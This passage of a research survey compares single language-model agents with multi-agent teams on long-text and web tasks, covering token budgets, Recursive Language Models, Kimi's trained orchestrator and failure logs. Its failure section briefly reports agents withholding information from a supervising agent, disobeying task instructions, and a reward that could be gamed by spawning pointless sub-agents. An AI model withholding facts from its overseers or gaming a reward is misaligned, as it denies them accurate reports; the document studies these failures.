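Matching budgets worked less well for Gemini, because Google treats the requested budget as a guide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the reported thinking tokens were similar for the single agent (637) and the sequential team (599), but the visible reasoning averaged 248 words for the single agent and 505 for the team. The results for the two open models are therefore more reliable. On MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the single agent beat the sequential team by 40.7% to 32.0% with the DeepSeek-trained model and by 26.0% to 22.9% with Qwen3.

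Tran and Kiela also found that, of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never reached and sometimes led it away from the question. In 23 of the team's 124 losses, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in 9 of its 72 losses. A team can evidently lose a fact between its members even when there is no long text to read.

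The experiment also didn't use long texts. The prompts contained the question but no documents, so the models had to answer from what they learned in training, and no agent had material that the others lacked. The results are good evidence about dividing the reasoning on a question among agents, but they don't show how well agents can share the work of reading a long text.

### When one model uses its context badly

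Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument covers reading. It rests on the data processing inequality, and the thinking budget doesn't appear in the proof.

They allow an exception for models that are not ideal readers. Neither what a single model takes in nor a team's notes can contain more information about the answer than the full text, but either can contain more than the other. If the text holds 10 bits about the answer, a model that reads it in one go might take in 5, while notes from careful workers might preserve 7, giving the team the advantage. This possibility underlies the crossover result of Xu and colleagues, in which dividing the text works better beyond some length.

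To test the exception, Tran and Kiela had Qwen3 write out its reasoning on MuSiQue with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, corrupted that text, and had the model answer from the corrupted version. When they masked 30% of the words or replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the team was better. When they deleted words, the single agent kept a small lead even at the highest level. It also stayed ahead when they inserted irrelevant sentences.

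The results show that a team can be more robust to misleading material. But the damage affected the model's own reasoning, which is a different problem from overlooking a sentence on page 300. A sequential team also writes out a result after every step, so it has several chances to recover from damaged reasoning, while the single agent has only one.

### What thinking tokens leave out

Two systems can do the same amount of reasoning and still use very different amounts of compute. For MuSiQue questions without documents, the prompts are short, so reasoning takes up most of the compute. With a long text, processing the input can take up a far larger share.

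GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. Suppose that a text has 200,000 tokens and that every system spends 2,000 thinking tokens in total. A chain splits the text into 25 chunks of 8,000 tokens, and each worker also writes a summary of 500 tokens, which the next agent reads. In a third system, four agents each read the whole text. Leaving aside the instructions and the final answer, the costs are:

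| System | Tokens of input | Tokens of output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 200,000 | 2,000 | $2.10 |
| Chain of 25 workers | 212,500 | 14,500 | $2.85 |
| Four agents that each read everything | 800,000 | 2,000 | $8.10 |

The thinking costs ten cents in every case. OpenAI charges separate rates for text it has already stored, so the last price could be lower.

The chain needs much less computation for attention than the single agent, but a user who pays a flat price per token saves no money from this. A chain becomes cheaper when its workers use a cheaper model, as SPD-RAG's workers did. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives $2 per million input tokens as the median price for comparable models. At that price, the chain's reading would cost about 43 cents instead of $2.13.

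Waiting time depends on how many tokens the agents have to write one after another. Four agents that each write 500 thinking tokens in parallel can finish thinking sooner than one agent that writes 2,000. The chain takes longest because its agents have to write all their summaries in sequence.

### Recursive Language Models

A single model can also avoid reading the whole text. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) stores the text as a variable in a Python session, which runs code piece by piece and keeps the results, instead of putting the whole text in the model's window. The root model, which receives the question, starts with only basic information, such as the text's length and a short extract. It writes code, the session runs it, and the model sees a shortened version of what the code prints. These steps repeat until the model gives an answer.

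The code can search the text for a word or split it into chunks. It can also send a chunk and a question to another language model call and store the reply in a variable. Because these calls can be inside a loop, a few lines of code can have a thousand agents read a thousand chunks.

For the Namibia question, the root model could search for "President of Namibia", find Nujoma, then search the whole text for his name. The order of the two chunks would make no difference, and the system might not need a second agent.

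Zhang, Kraska and Khattab give the root model instructions that include example strategies. In one, the code goes through a book section by section and gives each call the findings so far, which makes a chain. In another, the code sends the same question to a separate call for each of ten chunks, and a last call combines the answers, as with parallel workers. The model can use either, mix them or do something else.

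#### Gains over the plain model

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested this with GPT-5 as the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the other calls. They used the two OOLONG tests, multiple-choice questions about large codebases, and BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require evidence from several of 1,000 documents. The compaction system in the table summarizes the text whenever its context window fills up.

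| System | Code | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM without other agents | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with other agents | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Only the two OOLONG columns compare the RLM with a model that could read everything. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, so no BrowseComp-Plus collection fits, and its score of zero there does not measure how well it reads. Many of the code collections are also too long.

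On OOLONG the RLM gained 12 points, but the test has only 50 questions, so each score is uncertain by about 7 points. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is too large to be due to chance. The answers on that test are long lists of pairs, which the RLM can use a program to assemble from stored results, while the plain model has to write them out itself. Part of the gain may come from this difference in how the lists are produced.

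The RLM cost an average of $0.43 per question on OOLONG, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. On BrowseComp-Plus it averaged $0.99, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 it would cost for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents once. Costs varied widely between runs. The RLM's median run was cheaper than the plain model's, but a few runs in which the RLM had difficulty finding an answer pushed its average above the plain model's.

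The root model has to write good code. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, sometimes made thousands of calls for a simple task until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. They also let the called agents run code and make calls of their own. Two further levels of such calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 76.0. One further level lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0, below the 36.0 the model scored alone. Its programs contained many syntax errors, and more levels meant more programs that could fail.

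#### Do the extra agents help?

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated three of the tests at Apple. They used the same models, with and without calls to other agents. For GPT-5, the two sets of results are:

| Experiment | Other agents | Code | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 |
| Original | yes | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 |
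| Apple | no | 65.2 | 89.7 | 50.5 |
| Apple | yes | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |

The other agents improved all three scores in the original experiment, but in the repetition they lowered two and raised the OOLONG score by only 2.5 points, compared with 20 originally. With Qwen3-Coder, they still added 0.8 to 6.6 points in the repetition. Most of the benefit of an RLM on very long collections seems to come from keeping the text outside the context window and searching it with code, which one agent can do alone.

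Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a wider range of lengths and tasks. Below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than the plain model. It was most useful for code and structured data, and less useful for ordinary documents and long conversations, where a keyword search may miss relevant information.

They then had the model make eight separate attempts at each question and choose one based on how often the answers agreed, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With GPT-5 and no other agents, this raised the scores to 74.1 on code, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG. The eight attempts run in parallel, so they take little more time than one, but they use about eight times the computation, so this is not an equal-compute comparison.

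Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two other models on shorter texts, with 20 questions per condition and a single run. On OOLONG texts of up to 65,536 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone and 60.0% as an RLM. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% alone and 42.1% as an RLM, but this gain is mainly due to formatting, since Wang found that DeepSeek alone had worked out the answers and then explained them at length instead of using the required format.

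Both models scored 100% alone at finding a single hidden phrase. DeepSeek fell to 85% as an RLM and to 70% when the called agents could make further calls. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then to 344.5. In one failure, DeepSeek was asked to find "special magic numbers" in the text and instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which came from its training. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of program code instead of an answer. These samples are small, but they agree with the Apple results on short texts, which suggest that writing programs about a text may only slow down a model that can read it reliably.

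#### Stronger models and training

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) reports results for eight harder sets of tasks. The older Qwen3-30B averaged lower as an RLM than alone (15.3 against 22.6), while the newer Qwen3.8-27B averaged higher as an RLM (46.1 against 30.5).

One of the eight sets is a version of BrowseComp-Plus with about 456 million tokens, where the plain model scored zero. Without that set, Qwen3.8-27B averages 34.8 alone and 43.4 as an RLM, so the gain shrinks from 15.6 points to 8.6. The gain also varies with the task. The RLM raised the score from 69.1 to 85.3 on LongReason, where texts have about 118,000 tokens, but lowered it from 58.2 to 53.1 on ExpertLongBench, where they have about 31,000.

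Training the model to work as an RLM brought the average score to 58.5 and raised the ExpertLongBench score to 71.2. The training used artificial tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had designed for these eight sets, with different content. The plain model received no such training, so the final 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the RLM design alone.

Another of their experiments is fairer in this respect. They trained Qwen3-30B on short texts, once as a plain reader and once as an RLM, and tested both on texts 2 to 64 times longer. The plain reader often did better on the short training texts, but the RLM kept much more of its performance on the long ones. A program that works for ten chunks can often work for a thousand, and each call still gets a piece similar in length to those used in training.

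*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) gave each called agent its own files and tools. With GPT-5, the system scored 81.36% on OOLONG texts of up to four million tokens, compared with 71.75% for the coding agent Codex, which could already work with files. The gain is evidence that adding agents helps a system that can search, but it doesn't show how either system would compare with a model reading the whole text.

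### One model or many agents

An RLM looks like a single model to its user because it takes a text and a question and returns an answer. If it makes no calls to other agents, it is a single agent with a programming tool. When it does call them, its structure depends on the input and is more flexible than that of Graph of Agents, which uses a fixed formula to group the chunks and pick the next one. The root model in an RLM can determine during the run how many agents there are, what each one does, which chunks it reads and in what order, and where the results go.

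The same system can work as a single model or as a group of agents, depending on the question. Before its special training, Qwen3.8-27B called another agent in 43.2% of runs. In the rest, it relied on its own code and the parts of the text it printed. A third of all runs reached the limit of 40 rounds. After training, it called other agents in 97.4% of runs and reached the limit in 1.1%.

Single models in commercial products have also begun to keep some of their text outside the context window. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, earlier models summarized their work whenever the window filled up, and OpenAI acknowledges that each summary could lose details, such as why an attempted fix had failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes leave out. This lets a single agent recover facts it has forgotten, which an ordinary chain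 of workers cannot do.

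## Reports and failure records from deployed agent teams

Companies that sell agent products have described how their systems divide work, and researchers have collected logs of agent runs and classified the failures. Most of these agents also search the web, run programs or edit files, so this evidence is closer to everyday use than the benchmark comparisons are, but further from the task of reading a given text.

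### Anthropic's research system

*How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how the Research feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the research and creates sub-agents, each with its own context window and its own part of the question. They search in parallel and report to the lead agent, which either creates more sub-agents or writes the answer. A separate agent then adds the citations. The system usually uses three to five sub-agents, according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*.

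Anthropic chose this input-dependent structure because each discovery in research changes what to look for next, so nobody can fix the steps in advance.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 19 or from 40 to 76. The team's advantage was greatest on questions with many independent parts. Anthropic's example is naming all the board members of a large group of technology companies, where agents can look up each company's board separately. As in the Einstein and Lincoln example, each agent can work out what to look for from the question itself.

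A team also uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, or about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for the single agent. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-search test. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens, an advantage that Tran and Kiela removed by setting equal token budgets.

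Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent delegated badly, and some created 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each sub-agent a goal, an output format and clear limits to its task. The company also added rules about team size, such as one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison, so the developer still sets part of this input-dependent structure in advance.

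Missing facts are also easier to recover in a web search than in a divided text, because a sub-agent can search again, whereas a worker with one chunk can't look in the others. But nobody expects a sub-agent to cover the whole web, so a good result there doesn't show that a team would find every relevant sentence in a book.

Anthropic does not recommend agent teams for every task. They are less effective when the parts of the task depend closely on one another, as in most programming, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*.

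### Cognition's argument against divided context

Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the software-writing agent Devin. Yan's 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* argues against dividing such work among several agents. Its example is building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and the lead agent has to combine the two. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, an interview with jxnl (2025), Yan compared the loss of information between agents to a game of telephone.

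*Cognition / Devin* summarizes the essay's two principles. First, agents should share their full histories, because a single message leaves out the decisions that led to it. Second, every action contains unstated decisions, such as the visual style of the bird, and these conflict when agents make them separately. Yan therefore preferred one agent that works through the task in order.

Even splitting work into two steps caused errors in some earlier coding systems, where a large model described a change to a program and a small model carried it out. According to *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, the small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions, and developers now more often let one model do both steps. Yan didn't think that having agents discuss such problems with each other would, in 2025, be much more reliable than using a single agent.

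The essay is mainly about writing, and it relies on examples and experience rather than a measured comparison. Plushcap's *How and when to build multi agent systems* summarizes a comparison of the two companies' accounts, which points out that agents can split up reading more easily than writing. Two agents that read different chapters can't spoil each other's work. But a worker's summary also contains unstated decisions. When worker 9 leaves out Pohamba, it has decided that the succession doesn't matter, and the manager can't see that decision in the summary.

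Ten months later, Yan described three multi-agent arrangements that Cognition does use, according to gu-log's *context-engineering*. In the first, a reviewing agent checks code without seeing the history of the agent that wrote it. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. In the second, an agent consults another leading model, and in the third, a manager divides work among several agents and combines the results. Only one agent makes the changes in all three. The first arrangement qualifies the advice to share everything, because a reviewer without the writer's history may be less likely to repeat the writer's assumptions.

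### A trained lead agent

Anthropic used instructions to teach its lead agent to delegate. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trained its lead agent by reinforcement learning, as its Kimi Team describes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). In its system, Agent Swarm, the lead agent is called the orchestrator and can create sub-agents, give them tasks and wait for their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term agent swarm for any system in which a lead agent creates different sub-agents during the run and lets them work in parallel.

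Training updates only the lead agent. The sub-agents run on earlier, frozen versions of the model, and training treats their reports like results from any other tool. This avoids having to credit or blame each sub-agent for the final answer, which doesn't show which of them made mistakes. By contrast, MemAgent's training gives every memory update in an attempt the same reward or penalty.

The reward for an attempt is

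*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The first term rewards the lead agent for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself, which Kimi Team call serial collapse. That reward alone would encourage it to create sub-agents with pointless tasks, so the second term rewards tasks that sub-agents complete. The last term measures the quality of the result. The weights on the first two terms, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

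Kimi Team limit the number of critical steps in an attempt. Each stage's critical steps are the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the lead agent takes one step to create ten sub-agents, nine of which need five steps while the other needs 20. The stage has 21 critical steps. If the lead agent instead splits the long task among four sub-agents that need five steps each, the stage has six critical steps, though the total work is still 66 steps. Under this limit, the lead agent therefore learns to divide work evenly, which the clustering in Graph of Agents isn't designed to do.

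The number of agents, their roles and their tasks depend on the input, but the message paths are fixed because sub-agents report only to the lead agent and never see one another's work. A question involving facts that depend on one another, such as the one about Namibia, therefore takes several stages, as in PARSER.

#### Gains in accuracy and time

BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% on it as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. When the single agent simply discarded its accumulated history whenever its context window became too full, it scored 74.9%, which cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* shows a similarly small lead over such an agent for the next version. For the version after that, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports only single-agent scores.

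| Model | One agent | One agent that manages its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4 | 91.2 | – |

Kimi K3 has a context window of a million tokens, four times as large as its predecessors'. Without any context management, it scored higher on BrowseComp than the K2.6 swarm. Moonshot now runs Agent Swarm on K3 but published no BrowseComp score for that combination alongside these results, so it is unclear whether the swarm still helps.

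The swarm's advantage in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, K2.5 scored 72.7 alone and 79.0 as a swarm, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. As the required score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, while the swarm's stayed fairly low. But swarm tasks consume significantly more credits than single-agent tasks, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*.

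That help page also gives much lower BrowseComp scores than the technical report, 15.9% for one agent and 33.3% for the swarm. The gain of 17.4 points is nearly the same, but Moonshot doesn't explain why both scores are lower.

Moonshot's own test set comes closest to the task of reading a given text. It includes tasks with more than 100 documents, along with web searches, bulk downloads and writing very long texts. K2.5 scored 41.6 as a single agent and 58.3 as a swarm. The Kimi Team reports only overall scores, so the gain on the document tasks could be larger or smaller. The team also designed the tasks to reward parallel work.

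*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other industrial system in its sample whose developer had disclosed training the lead agent this way. The published details are not enough to reproduce the training. Developers decide which comparisons to publish, and they are unlikely to write a technical report about an arrangement that brought no gain.

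### Failures in recorded runs

Logs of failed runs are less selective in this respect. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven systems on more than 200 tasks. The systems include ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents act as the managers, programmers and testers of a software company. Six experts read the logs without a fixed list of errors, named the problems they saw and grouped them into 14 types, a classification known as MAST.

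To test the definitions, three annotators labelled the same runs independently, discussed their differences, revised the definitions and repeated the process with new runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, reached 0.88. Kappa is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model that applied the same labels agreed with the experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, because most types of failure are absent from most runs.

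The model made it possible to label a larger collection of runs, 1,642 in the later version of the paper. The table lists the failure types most relevant to lost information and specification, each as a percentage of all recorded failures. A run can have several failures.

| Type of failure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't follow the task's requirements | 11.0 | 11.8 |
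| Agent loses part of the conversation history | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Conversation starts again without reason | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Agent withholds information | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Agent ignores another agent's input | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Agent doesn't ask for clarification | 11.7 | 6.8 |

The four types closest to forgetting and context loss, including lost history and ignored input, make up less than 8% of the failures in both versions. In one example of withheld information, an agent operating a phone app finds that the login requires a phone number but doesn't report this to the supervising agent, which keeps supplying the wrong username until the task fails.

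Specification seems to matter far more, but the reported figures don't measure the share of failures caused by badly written tasks. The earlier version attributed 41.8% of failures to specification issues, and the later one attributed 44.2% to system design. Both categories include agents that repeat steps or don't recognize when to stop. The entry for task requirements counts agents that disobey their instructions, even if those instructions were clear.

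The small share of failures attributed to lost information doesn't transfer to long texts either. Most of the tasks involve programming, mathematics or the use of apps, and no system splits a book among several agents. The models are also old. *ToMAS* (2026) lists them as GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama. The logs also provide little evidence about Cognition's concern that several agents might make conflicting changes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) looked for one kind of conflict over shared data in 600 of the runs and found none, probably because most of these systems pass messages instead of changing the same data.

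#### Different systems, different failures

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the MAST labels to failed runs in which an agent could consult a stronger model. The most common failures were incorrect verification and ignored input, which is rare in the original collection. On software tasks, ignored input was especially common when the agent didn't decide for itself when to get advice. Agents ignored advice much less often on customer-service tasks. The share of each failure depends on how the agents communicate and on their task, so one collection can't provide a general rate for context loss.

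*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a fixed sequence of agents, similar to a chain of readers, that had to estimate the probability of an event. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the sequence produced a confident estimate based on very little. The manager in a chain of readers has the same difficulty, because a fluent summary doesn't show how much the workers found.

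Input-dependent systems can also fail before the agents start on the problem. AgentVerse asks a language model to choose a team for each task and list its members in a set format. A fixed pipeline doesn't need this list. *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Formatting errors, in which the system produced no final answer, accounted for 52.9% of the failures on a set of general knowledge questions and 57.4% of those on mathematics. Stronger models make fewer formatting errors, so this weakness has probably become less important.

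*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how communication breaks down over several rounds of discussion, but only in runs that ended with a wrong answer. A record like this can't show that communication failures caused the wrong answers, because the same failures may be just as common in runs that ended with a right answer.

#### How far the labels can be trusted

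Later studies found less agreement between annotators than MAST, which reported a kappa of 0.88. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted failures into four categories based on MAST and reached a kappa of 0.62 for the main category. All three traced the failure to the same point in the run in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had three annotators discuss uncertain cases until they all agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps the disagreements, arguing that experts can reasonably differ about what the agents should have done. For example, if worker 9 leaves out Pohamba, one annotator may blame the worker and another may blame the developer for giving it too little context.

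Annotators can also overlook failures. *MASIF* (2026) covers implicit failures, flaws in the agents' work that don't appear as explicit errors, in 1,048 runs from the MAST collection and 780 new runs of web search and research systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the flaws, finding 383 in 165 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team, and 119 in 100 runs of MrlX, a research system that used a small Qwen model. Yet Magentic-One failed 68% of its tasks and MrlX 96%, so the number of recorded flaws does not reliably indicate how often a system fails.

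Two people then checked 45 of the 1,828 runs and found 21 flaws that Gemini had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both, which suggests that each missed some too. Facts lost from a long text would be even harder to spot, because an annotator would have to compare every summary with the chunk it summarizes.

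## How predictable the two kinds of system are

Predictability can mean several things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. It can mean that two runs on the same text and question give the same answer, that a small change to the text or question doesn't overturn the answer, that a developer can forecast how well the system will do on a new task, or that a person can find the step that caused a wrong answer. A fixed pipeline sounds more predictable than a structure computed for each text, but it may not be more predictable in all of these senses.

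Much depends on what the developer fixes in advance:

| What can vary | Chain in page order | Chow-Liu ordering | Graph of Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping of the chunks | nothing | nothing | varies with the text |
| Reading order | nothing | varies with the text and question | varies with the text, question and summaries |
| Wording of the summaries | varies | varies | varies |

Graph of Agents uses the current summary to pick the next chunk, so a different summary can lead to a different chunk. The worker for that chunk then writes another summary, which affects the next choice. Chow-Liu ordering avoids this feedback because it computes the whole order before the first worker writes anything.

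### Agreement between repeated runs

The five runs of Chain-of-Agents in page order showed that a fixed route does not guarantee the same answer every time. Those runs used some randomness in choosing words, but setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation, because the service that runs the model can introduce small differences. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, includes six runs at temperature zero on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The number of correct answers varied by 13, or 0.84 percentage points. The total was steady, but more individual answers could have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

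Systems that choose their own steps can vary in more ways than fixed pipelines. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a working system that answers questions about product documentation. A model in the system decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings.

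The average run found the right page for 61.5% of the questions. The system found it in all ten runs for 50.9%, in only some runs for 18.5% and in none for 30.6%. A single run can't distinguish this system from one that finds the page for the same 61.5% of questions every time.

The answers varied too. Ten runs per question give 45 pairs of answers for each question, or 33,255 pairs in all. A judge model found that 8,092 of these pairs, about 24%, did not convey the same answer. For each of those pairs, Karan Gupta and colleagues then looked for the first step at which the two runs differed.

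| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Tools or document collections chosen | 5.9% |
| Searches | 43.9% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

For one question about usage reports, the first run began with four searches and another with three. Differences in the number of opening searches account for 20.1% of the differing pairs, nearly half of those assigned to searches. Setting that number by a fixed rule based on the question would be an obvious remedy, but its effect is untested. The method assigns each pair to its earliest difference, so two runs with different searches might have written different answers even if their searches had matched. Among the pairs that differed only in the final text, 185 contained directly contradictory claims.

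Choosing its own searches did not help this system find the right page. A simpler version that searched once found it in 61.8% of runs. The freer system gave more complete answers (97.0%, against 74.4% for the simpler version), but the retrieved documents supported fewer of its claims (82.9% against 95.7%).

This warning applies most directly to systems in which a model plans the work, such as Anthropic's research system or a Recursive Language Model. It applies less directly to Graph of Agents, where a formula picks the next chunk and the developer sets the number of groups. If the clustering starts from random centres, it can produce different groups in different runs. The developer can prevent this by fixing the random seed, but the feedback from the summaries is harder to remove.

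Consistent behaviour also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs of four models, some agents repeated the same steps every time and still gave a wrong answer. Across repeated runs on identical input, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2. All four models were right more often on tasks where they behaved consistently, partly because easy tasks encourage both consistency and correct answers. On easy tasks alone, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 16.5 points higher when it behaved consistently, while Claude's was almost the same.

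In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) recorded 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks and proposed a consistency score as a proxy for reliability when the correct answer is unknown. Such a score can flag a doubtful answer, but it will miss an agent that makes the same mistake each time.

#### What the lower variance of Graph of Agents means

The similarity between the notes and the question varied less for Graph of Agents than for the chain, and Joo and colleagues attribute this difference to the chain's rigid reading order. They measured the variance across different questions and texts, so it doesn't show whether two runs on the same question would agree.

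This variance is also that of a proxy, the similarity between the selected chunks and the question. Graph of Agents selects chunks for that similarity, so it should be steady if the selection works. The F1 scores are closer to what a user cares about, but each is an average over three runs, so they don't show how many answers changed between runs. Running each question ten times on both systems, as in the documentation study, would show how much each system's answers vary.

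### Small changes to the text or question

The two kinds of system are sensitive to different changes. Suppose that a lawyer uploads 40 documents and a colleague uploads the same documents in another order. To a chain, these are different inputs, because it reads in the order it receives. The best-of-five results suggest that such a change can matter a good deal for collections of separate articles. Graph of Agents and Chow-Liu ordering pay no attention to the original order, so if each document were exactly one chunk, both would compute the same arrangement for both lawyers. (In practice a chunk can contain the end of one document and the start of the next, so a new order changes the chunks as well.)

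If the question is reworded, a fixed chain still reads the same chunks in the same order, though its workers may write different notes. An input-dependent system may change its route. In the earlier Chow-Liu example, the system read chunk 4, on Nujoma, before chunk 1, on his successor, Pohamba. If a new wording made chunk 1 slightly more similar to the question than chunk 4, the order would change from 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 to 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, and the system would read about Pohamba before reading who the first President was.

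Such a switch can happen when two chunks have nearly equal scores. If one scores 0.612 and the other 0.610, a trivial edit can reverse which one the system reads first. The switch may do no harm, since both orders can lead to the same answer, but the developer can't tell from the size of an edit how much of the route it will change.

Adding a paragraph near the beginning of a text can change the chunks in every system, because it pushes later sentences across chunk boundaries. A chain still processes the chunks in order, but in Graph of Agents the new chunks have new embeddings, which can also change how they are grouped.

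Joo and colleagues found that the average score of Graph of Agents changed little across several document embedding models. Two embedding models could still lead to different answers on many individual questions if their gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

### Forecasting the best arrangement

Ideally, a developer would know which arrangement suits a task before building all of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by testing five arrangements on the same tasks. The table includes each arrangement's average success rate and average number of turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

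| Arrangement | How it works | Success | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | one agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | three agents work separately, and a last step combines their results | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Centralized | a lead agent directs three others and combines their results | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralized | three agents discuss the task in several rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | a lead agent directs the others, who can also message one another | 45.2% | 44.3 |

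The study tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ranged from GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first version used four sets of tasks: financial research, questions that require searching many web pages, office work with 16 software tools, and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. Nine models, five arrangements and four task sets made 180 configurations. A later version added software repair and command-line tasks with eight of the models, bringing the total to 260.

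#### How equal the budgets were

Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and Kim and colleagues say they also matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Other figures in the study suggest the match was loose. The single agent achieved 67.7 units of success per 1,000 tokens and the centralized team 21.5. Since their success rates were almost equal, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The settings also allowed the single agent ten steps, while three agents could take 45 in total, with three steps each in each of five rounds.

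The teams' gains may therefore come partly from extra work, as in Anthropic's comparison. Where a team did worse than one agent, it did so despite the advantage of that extra work.

#### Gains and losses by task

The differences between tasks were much larger than the averages suggest. The table gives the single agent's success rate on the original tasks and each team's relative change from it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
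|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

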